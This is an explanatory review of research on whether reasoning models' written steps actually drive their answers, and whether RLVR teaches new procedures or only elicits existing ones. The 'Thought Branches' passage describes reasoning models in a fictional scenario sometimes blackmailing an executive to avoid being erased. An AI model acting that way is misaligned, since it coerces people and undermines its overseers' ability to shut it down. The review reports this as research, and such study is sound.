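Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the written steps have to be about the problem being solved. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each route, the training text showed the steps of A* search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths.

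A* keeps a list of squares that it has reached but not yet explored. Each square's score is the number of steps taken to reach it plus the number of rows and columns it is away from the goal. A square 6 steps from the start, and 3 rows and 4 columns from the goal, scores 13. A* explores the square with the lowest score, adds its neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it explores the goal. The written trace records each square added to the list and each square explored, so a program can replay it and detect the first illegal step.

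The researchers trained one network on 500,000 mazes with correct traces. For another, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the search from a different maze but with its own correct route. A third network saw only mazes and routes. This table shows how often each found a valid route:

| Text before the route in training | Mazes like those in training | New mazes with long corridors | New cave-like mazes |
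|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct trace | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Trace from another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The network trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, but it solved slightly more of the familiar mazes than the network trained on correct traces. The gap was much larger when the researchers repeated the experiment with training mazes that contained loops: the network trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1%, and the one trained on correct traces solved 56.2%.

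They then trained the networks further by RLVR, using the group-based method DeepSeek used. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5% for the network trained on shuffled traces, though its traces remained invalid. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Better scores after reinforcement learning therefore do not show that a model has become better at the procedure it writes out.

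In a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati's group suggests that traces may help because they provide "a consistent pattern in the training data", regardless of what they mean. One of the maze experiments supports this. Accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, but recovered when they shuffled all of them. A network trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content, whereas one trained on both kinds cannot distinguish which to use.

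An irrelevant trace may work much like dots, by giving the network many extra positions. The network also gets some serial steps from writing the route one move at a time. The longer training text may also have helped the network learn about mazes in general. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

It is also weak evidence about how the network with correct traces found its routes. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of that network's correct routes came after a trace with no illegal steps, and it is hard to see how a network could write such traces without carrying out most of A* in the text. The network with shuffled traces solved the mazes some other way, which shows that the task doesn't require a valid trace, but a network that writes a valid trace may still rely on it.

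Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that even the correct traces taught only the style of the algorithm. They trained a network on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and it solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range. It solved 35.0% of mazes that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. This is a serious failure for a network that is supposed to have learned A*. However, networks that track cups also tend to lose their place in lists longer than those they were trained on, so the maze network could have failed because it had trouble fetching the right item rather than because it lacked the procedure.

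The paper's most informative result for larger models is in its appendix, where the researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 mazes of the same kind. One version was trained with no traces, one with shuffled traces and one with correct traces, with the traces written in structured English. All three solved at least 98% of familiar mazes. On mazes with long corridors, the model solved 78.2% with no trace, 76.6% with shuffled traces and 99.3% with correct ones.

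Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those for the small networks. But on corridor mazes, irrelevant traces no longer helped, and correct ones raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. On cave-like mazes, however, the model did better with no trace (61.5%) than with correct traces (53.4%). The researchers also note that its pretraining data may have included maze problems. Still, the corridor result means we can't conclude from the small networks that language models in general gain nothing from correct steps.

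*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) extends the shuffling experiment to school-level mathematics. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly without ever writing a valid trace. Even when a model was trained only on valid traces, 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems came with an invalid one. The model cannot have reached those answers simply by following each written step. The paper warns that the network may still have done useful reasoning internally when the trace is invalid.

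### Altering one step of a finished chain

These experiments compare models trained in different ways. Another approach takes a chain that an existing reasoning model has written, changes one step, and measures the effect on the answer. The best-known study of this kind comes from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, gave every sentence in a chain a score for its causal effect:

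1. They cut the chain off after the sentence and add the words "The final result is", which makes the model answer at once.
2. They record how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached with the full chain.
3. They change the numbers in the sentence by up to 3 and record the probability again. If there are no numbers, they delete the sentence.
4. They repeat the comparison after changing the numbers in all the earlier sentences as well.
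5. The score is the average of the two differences, ignoring their signs.

The second comparison accounts for sentences that repeat an earlier result, since changing the second copy may have no effect while the first is intact. Suppose the change lowers the probability from 95% to 94% when the earlier text is intact, and from 40% to 10% when the earlier text is altered. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.30) / 2, or 0.155.

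Zhao and colleagues count a sentence as "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning an average effect of at most half a percentage point. In a 2026 revision that covers newer models, nearly 60% of the sentences Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH problems were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super. Most low-scoring sentences were calculations, and they were mixed in with influential ones throughout the chain.

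The score picks out sentences that matter. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the sentences from Nemotron3-Super's chains, the model kept most of its accuracy. When they removed the highest-scoring sentences instead, accuracy fell quickly.

In one of their examples of a decorative passage, a problem asks for the side of the octagon that remains after cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. The model calculates 10√2 − 10 and gets 4.14. It then writes "Wait", repeats the subtraction with more decimal places for √2, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this second calculation scored below 0.005.

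But a check should have little effect when there is nothing to correct. For example, a program may start again if two totals disagree. On most runs the totals agree and the check changes nothing, but removing it would make the program less reliable.

Zhao and colleagues partly answer this using cases in which the earlier steps contained errors, a later check was correct, and the model still gave the wrong answer. They added a steering vector to the model's internal activations to make it draw more on a given sentence. At best, this corrected about 51% of the cases. The right information was therefore in the text, but the model had failed to use it. However, the method forces an immediate answer, so the model had no chance to detect that two results disagreed and write more about it, which is how a check normally leads to a correction.

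### Why a small effect can mislead

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering even an important step often left the answer unchanged, and attributes this to the model recovering the result from other steps. If so, an unchanged answer after a single edit doesn't show that the model can do without the information in that step.

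Redundancy also grows with length. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that steps that change the chance of a correct answer are much more common when a model's thinking mode is off than when it is on. The model's chains have dozens of steps or slightly over a hundred with the mode off, and hundreds or more than a thousand with it on. So some of the idle text in reasoning models may come from training them to write at length.

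The end of the chain can distort the measurement too. Many test chains finish with a line such as "The answer is 12". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to copy this line when they give their answer. If an experimenter changes a step in the middle and leaves the last line alone, the answer usually stays the same, even if the model needed that step to produce the line. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by deleting everything after the altered step.

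*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced a step that its method had flagged as idle with a step of the same length from another problem. Across 1,733 chains, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered it by 2.0 points.

The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, where replacing even the flagged steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Each step in these puzzles depends on earlier ones, and a model cannot supply a replaced step from general knowledge. The puzzles resemble the cup puzzle more than a typical mathematics test does. A capable model may do much of an easy problem without its chain, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on 45% of Greenblatt's problems, so a step it doesn't need there might be essential in a harder problem.

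### Letting the model write the rest again

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) proposed a different test in *Thought Anchors*. They have the model complete the chain 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they keep only the completions in which the model replaces the sentence with something that has a different meaning. If the final answers in these completions differ from those in the first set, the sentence affected the answer.

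This comparison is clean in one important respect, because both groups start from the same text and therefore the same internal state. Only the sentence and what follows it can differ. The model can also react to the new sentence, which it can't do when it has to answer at once.

Bogdan and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They studied one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. When they made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most. When they used resampling instead, the most important sentences set out a plan or went back over an earlier step.

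In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considered 5 × 4 = 20. This is wrong, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the model's chance of ending with the right answer fell. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. It later obtained 419,430, calculated that this number has 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its work and found the mistake. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 would not have shown that the decision mattered, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

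Calculations have the opposite problem. Once the model starts converting 66666 to decimal, it almost always writes 419,430. Resampling gives that sentence a low score because the model rarely writes anything else, even if every later step depends on the number. The method is good at finding the decisions that change a chain's direction, but it cannot show whether later steps use a result that the model was almost certain to write.

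To look for such links, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the network's attention to one sentence and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. In the base-16 example, blocking the sentence with 419,430 strongly affected the predictions for the sentence that introduced a check of that number and the one that confirmed it. This is direct evidence that later steps used a written result, but it comes from one example, and blocking attention puts the network in a situation that did not occur in training. Across the 20 chains, the links found by blocking attention correlated only weakly with those found by resampling, at 0.20 on average.

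The study also found that some attention heads, the parts of an attention step that select what to read, concentrate on a few sentences. These heads focused more narrowly in the reasoning model than in its base model, and disabling them reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. Training may therefore have strengthened the network's ability to find key sentences, but a difference of degree in existing heads is weak evidence for a new internal mechanism.

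### Text the model would not have written

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that after a sentence is deleted from a reasoning chain, models often write the same idea again a little later. So they resampled until the idea was absent from the whole chain, and only then measured the effect of removing it.

In their main test, a fictional AI system learns from company emails that an executive plans to erase it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models given this scenario sometimes responded with blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that survival comes first, were easy to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on what the model did. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

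Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. When they wrote the sentences themselves or took them from another chain, the rate of blackmail changed little, and models often ignored the sentences or quickly overrode them. When they instead sampled repeatedly from the model at the same point and chose a continuation with the required meaning, the effect was much larger and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The altered numbers that Zhao and colleagues used also came from outside the model's own chain, so their scores may understate how much a model relies on its own sentences. However, this evidence comes mainly from decisions about what to do, and models may respond differently to a wrong number in a calculation.

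Another of their experiments shows that the text can carry information forward. A 14-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. The researchers selected 40 chains in which the model chose that option without mentioning the hint. For each chain, they then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the beginning of the chain, and let it finish.

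The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's option, and the increase was usually gradual. Only the copied text could have carried the hint's influence into the second run. Each sentence had shifted the reasoning slightly, for example because the model recalled one fact instead of another. The chain was an incomplete account of why the model answered as it did, but later steps still built on it.

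### Which steps carry state

The case that models rely on the text is strongest for intermediate results that later steps need and that the network cannot easily recompute in one pass. Complexity theory implies that the text must carry such results in the cup puzzle once the list is long enough, unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. The logic puzzles and Qwen3-8B's results on corridor mazes are consistent with this, and blocking attention to 419,430 shows that a model uses one such result. None of these experiments establishes how common such steps are in the long chains of the strongest models.

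Plans and decisions to backtrack record a different kind of state, which is the part of the task the model is working on, much as a program tracks its current instruction. The evidence from resampling is good for the models tested, but the evidence on mathematics comes from ten problems and a single distilled model.

Repeated results and checks made after the answer has settled often don't affect the answer in that run. The same can be true of explanations of motive, as it was of the sentences about self-preservation. Only runs that contain an error can show whether a check works, and Zhao and colleagues found that checks sometimes don't work.

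Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that negative findings from small open models may not apply to the newest systems. This objection is strongest against the maze experiments, which mostly used networks trained on a single task. It is weaker against Zhao and colleagues' finding of many idle steps in a trillion-parameter model. Outsiders cannot settle the question for the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their raw reasoning chains.

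According to Quanta Magazine's summary, the Northeastern and Berkeley study found that 30% to 60% of steps had minimal causal impact. Even at the upper end, 40% of the steps had a measurable effect. An algorithm can run on very little text. A model tracking the cups needs only the current order and its place in the list, even if it writes many other remarks in between.

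## Base models given hundreds of attempts

The most direct way to test whether training has taught a model a new procedure is to give the starting model many attempts and see whether it ever succeeds. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University, published a large test of this kind, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared open models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the versions without RLVR usually solved as many problems or more. The paper is the best-known evidence that RLVR elicits abilities the starting model already has.

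### How pass@k works

The measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 92%.

Researchers do not know p, so they draw n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate

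pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the result over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains no correct one. If 2 of 128 attempts at a problem are correct, its pass@64 is about 75%.

A trained model can score higher than its base model at small k and lower at large k. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of 90% of the problems in a test, and no chance on the rest. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on each of 60% of the problems, and no chance on the others.

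| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 54% |
| 256 | 83% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at about 110 attempts. Training has made the model 60 times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve at least a third of the problems that the base model could eventually solve.

### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and versions of these models that other researchers had trained with RLVR. The six tests ranged from school-level word problems to AIME 2024. The base and trained versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The team sampled 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger tests and 1,024 on AIME and another small competition set.

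The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two models trained with stronger recipes started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The team found the same pattern in programming and in math problems with images.

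The lists of solved problems are more informative than the totals. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

The evidence that RLVR shrinks the set of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it fails to enlarge it. Yue and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and its accuracy on new competition problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1% at one attempt. At 256 attempts, the trained versions scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and the base model scored 69.1%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained versions finished slightly ahead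 of the base model. A clear loss appeared with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, accuracy rose from 25.1% to 28.3% at one attempt but fell from 68.3% to 63.9% at 256 attempts.

### Right answers from wrong chains

A model with enough attempts can get the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

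Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On the school-level set GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and at least one chain was correct for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without a chain. This left seven rarely solved problems for the base model. They set one aside as ambiguous and found a correct chain for five of the other six. For the trained model, they found a correct chain for four of six problems.

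One of the two base-model chains that the paper prints as correct shows how difficult this judgement is. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. After two failed tries, the model sets up the right equation. It then adds the four ownership totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73, through a sound approach but faulty arithmetic. The model may also have seen the answer in its pretraining text.

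*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain are correct. In the example with 2 correct answers in 128 attempts, if one of those two answers had a flawed chain, the result for k = 64 would fall from 75% to 50%.

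One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge every chain several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the Tsinghua study. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024 when measured by CoT-pass@k, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam took place after the cutoff for the base model's training data. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

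The AIME result is good evidence that the base model's high scores include many lucky answers. It is weaker evidence that the base model could not produce valid solutions, because the judge required each chain to be complete as well as accurate, and a chain that used the right method but skipped steps could fail. The researchers checked difficult cases by hand and got similar results under three voting rules, so simple judging errors are a less likely explanation.

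Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the chain. Suppose 10% of a model's chains are valid, and that valid chains give the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 5% of the time. Under DeepSeek's scoring method, valid chains then receive an average weight of about +2.24 and invalid ones about −0.25, so training makes valid chains more common. Their proof assumes that valid chains lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do, and that the attempts include both successes and failures. The proof describes elicitation, because the model already produces some valid chains before training.

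Programming tests avoid this problem because a wrong program rarely passes every check by luck. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, at up to 1,024 attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the same two models with 2,048 attempts. The starting model scored slightly higher than the trained one, with 62.8% against 62.5% on version 5 and 64.1% against 63.4% on version 6. The trained model's lead may disappear between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or differences in prompts and settings may explain the conflict.

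### What "already in the distribution" means

Yue and colleagues go beyond the pass@k curves and conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths are already in the base model's output distribution. They base this partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a coin toss. For each of two AIME problems, they took 16 chains from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's chains was low, similar to its perplexity on its own most typical chains.

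This test covers only two problems, and it can miss the kind of novelty at issue because perplexity averages over all the tokens. The solution that depends on twelve one-in-ten choices, for example, turns up about once in a trillion attempts by the base model. If the chain has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each of the others a probability of 1, the chain's perplexity is only 1.03, close to the minimum of 1.

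The theoretical argument is that RLVR can never reinforce a solution outside the model's support (the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above zero), because RLVR rewards only what the model itself writes.

But Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every token some probability, so its support contains every possible text. The usual test settings do set some probabilities to zero, since both their study and Yue and colleagues' excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held roughly 5% of the probability. Apart from that, the argument matters in practice only if we set a threshold for how improbable a solution must be before we treat it as absent.

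Wu and colleagues calculate what an ideal form of RLVR would do to a single question. It multiplies the weight of every correct chain by the same factor, w, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the original chance of a correct answer is c, the new chance is

w c / (1 − c + w c)

When w is 1,000, a success rate of one in a thousand rises to about 50%, but a success rate of one in a trillion rises only to about one in a billion. So a solution can be too rare for this amount of training to help, even if its initial probability is not zero.

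The calculation treats each question separately, but real training changes weights that the network uses for all questions. Practice on easy problems can therefore raise or lower the chance of solving a hard one that has never earned a reward. Pass@k never falls in the ideal calculation, so the losses that researchers observe must come from features of real training that the calculation omits.

Small improvements at each step can also multiply. Suppose a method needs 100 right choices in a row and the base model makes each with probability 0.9. It completes the method about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9^100), so it has less than a 1% chance of completing it in 256 attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.99, the model completes the method 37% of the time.

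In this example, the base model usually got each choice right. The change could be called elicitation because training added no unfamiliar step, or a new procedure because the base model would be unlikely to complete the whole method within 256 attempts, or even 1,024. Researchers could distinguish this case from one in which the base model lacks a key idea by supplying part of the solution. Given the first 50 choices, the base model in this example would finish about once in 194 tries, whereas a model missing an idea needed in the second half would still fail.

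### Choosing among familiar methods

If RLVR mostly elicits methods a model already has, it should change how often the model uses each method more than how well each method works. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) tested this in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, using long sums, number theory, geometry and a number puzzle. The puzzle might be to make 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7 by adding and subtracting.

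They collected chains from the model as it was before RLVR and sorted them into patterns, such as checking after every step or only at the end. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave a model the beginning of a chain that followed that pattern and let the model finish the chain.

After RLVR, the models used the more successful patterns more often, but the success rates of the individual patterns sometimes barely changed, most clearly in the number puzzle. Better selection alone can raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a model has two patterns, one that works 80% of the time and another that works 30% of the time. If it uses the better one for 20% of its attempts, it will be right 40% of the time. If it raises that share to 95%, it will be right 77.5% of the time without having improved at either pattern.

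This is direct evidence of elicitation, but the design makes a new procedure hard to detect. The patterns were identified in the model's chains before RLVR, so a method that appeared only afterwards would have had no category. Research that looks inside the network partly avoids this problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) takes that approach and reports that training changed the output probabilities rather than the internal representation of arithmetic errors.

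### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a recipe meant to keep a model exploring over a much longer run. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), ProRL's developers claim that such training expands the model's reasoning boundary and keeps it ahead of its starting model.

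Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, checked this with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The starting model has 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains by distillation. These are some of their results on generated puzzles:

| Task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Larger number of attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
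| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |
| Counting legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

In graph colouring puzzles, where linked points must have different colours, the share counted as newly solvable depends heavily on how many attempts the starting model gets. It solved 28.7% of the puzzles within 256 attempts, so a researcher who stopped there would have counted about 70% as newly solvable. After 4,096 attempts, that share would have been only about 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model can already carry out the individual operations but seldom combines them into a complete solution, as in the example of 100 choices.

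On boxnet, the trained model still led by about 15 points at 16,384 attempts. This result is the best candidate here for a real expansion, although the starting model's score was still rising. Some of the apparent gains on these puzzles may come from learning the required answer format. ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection, and the researchers had to adjust the prompts and the checker to score the starting model's answers fairly.

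Across all the standard tests, a later version of ProRL, with longer training, solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can gain new abilities even when its total falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most standard training is on problems where pass@256 has no room to rise. The model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, which already implies a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

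In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model rarely solved.

Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no successes to reinforce, these updates could only make the failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 still rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This contradicts the claim that RLVR can never extend what a model solves in 256 attempts. It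 does not show that the added solutions use a method new to the base model, since discouraging common failures also makes rare solutions more likely.

Zero successes in 256 attempts is also only weak evidence that the base model cannot produce a solution. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 86, at 95% confidence. Even after 8,192 failures, it could be as high as about 1 in 2,700. Some problems classed as unsolvable will therefore be solved simply because someone draws more samples.

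In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported a much larger gain. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows where its current limit lies.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 problems near that limit, half of which the model has solved only after many attempts and half not at all. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
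3. Ordinary RLVR follows, on problems chosen to match the model's current level.

After three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had left unsolved, but failed about 38 that the base models had solved. For all five models, the underlying counts of unsolved problems disagree in places with the paper's percentages, so these counts are best treated as approximate.

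The low baseline scores are another reason for doubt. One of the five baselines is the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions, yet here it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. An unsuitable prompt or a short output limit could cause such a low score, in which case part of the gain might come from learning to finish an answer under those conditions. Any new methods may also have come from the stronger model's solutions. The result suggests that a little teaching can make problems solvable when RLVR alone has no correct answers to reward.

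Full distillation has a similar effect. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with its base model, and the distilled model scored higher at every number of attempts, which also shows that pass@k can detect an expansion when there is one. Wu and colleagues trained one base model in two ways on the same problems, by imitating written solutions and by RLVR. On Minerva at 256 attempts, the base model scored 63.2%, the imitation-trained version 66.9%, and the RLVR-trained version 55.2%.

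### From solved problems to procedures

Pass@k counts solved problems, regardless of the procedure used to solve them. A base model that found a word by leafing through a dictionary would get the same score as a trained model that found it by repeated halving. Equal scores at high k therefore cannot rule out a new procedure. The hand-checked chains do not rule one out either, because Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's chains were valid but did not report whether those chains used the trained model's methods.

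A trained model's lead at high k can come from many small gains in reliability, so it doesn't prove that the model learned a new procedure. Pass@k is most useful as a first filter. If the base model solves a problem within a few hundred attempts by the same method as the trained model, that method is not new. If it fails thousands of times, the case is worth examining step by step, and puzzles that the base model never solves are cleaner cases.

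The models in these studies are also small compared with today's frontier models. Wen and colleagues note that most research on RLVR uses models of up to 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive, while a current open model such as Kimi-K2.6 has around a trillion. In slides for NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues extended their comparison to models with 72 billion parameters and to Magistral Medium, which they described as near the frontier at the time, and found the same pattern. They restricted their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community, and suggested that larger models, more varied training tasks and better exploration might overcome the limit.

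## Manufactoria: training on puzzles the starting model never solves

Problems that a model never solves, however often it tries, are a better place to look for a new procedure. In September 2025, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley built a test of this kind around an old computer game, Manufactoria. Their paper, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), introduced DELTA, a benchmark of programming problems generated in families. On one family, called HAS, a small model found no solutions in 128 attempts per puzzle before reinforcement learning (RL) and solved practically every puzzle after it. The researchers conclude that RL can discover strategies that the starting model could not carry out.

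### Sorting robots by their tapes

In Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010, robots arrive carrying strips of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that sends each robot to the right exit. The factory has two kinds of machine. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end. In a blog post, Sun and colleagues compare the factory to a Turing machine that can read only at the left of its tape and write only at the right.

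The game takes place on a grid, which the researchers replaced with a small text language of their own. Each prompt explains the language in full and then sets a task. In the HAS family, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given run of colours anywhere. For the run blue, red, this program is enough:

```
START start:
    NEXT look
PULLER_RB look:
    [R] look
    [B] found_blue
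PULLER_RB found_blue:
    [R] end
    [B] found_blue
END end
```

The first puller discards reds until it reaches a blue. The second puller accepts the robot if the next colour is red. If the next colour is another blue, the robot stays at the second puller, because that blue could begin the run. If the tape runs out, the program has no path for the robot, and it is rejected. A robot with the tape R B B R goes through each puller twice and then reaches the end.

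Sun and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that no model saw such puzzles in pretraining. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, and the text language is new. They wrote new puzzle families instead of reusing the game's levels. They also argue that building everything from two kinds of machine requires different strategies than ordinary programming.

The first two reasons are convincing, but the third is weak for HAS. Computer science courses routinely teach students to find a run of symbols with a small machine that tracks how much of the run it has read. The model was therefore almost certainly familiar with the method, even though the language was new to it.

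### From no reward to full marks

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 742 HAS puzzles and kept another 100 for testing. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test case. Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Over 100 puzzles, that is 12,800 failures, which is still compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,300.

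Training then went through three stages:

1. **Pass or fail.** At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. When all 16 fail, DeepSeek's method gives every attempt a weight of zero, and the model made no progress.
2. **Partial credit.** Starting again, the researchers rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with hardly any programs fully correct.
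3. **Pass or fail again.** They continued from the partly trained model. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and the final model solved the whole test set.

Training with partial credit could stall because a program that rejects every robot passes all the test cases in which rejection is correct. A model can therefore earn a moderate score with a program that never checks for the run.

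The paper gives the share of fully correct programs after the second stage as under 0.01% in one place and under 1% in another. At 768 programs per step, that is at most about one correct program every 13 steps by the first figure, or seven or eight per step by the second. Over the 450 steps, the model wrote about 346,000 programs, or roughly 466 for each training puzzle, so even a very low success rate would have produced some correct programs for training to reinforce.

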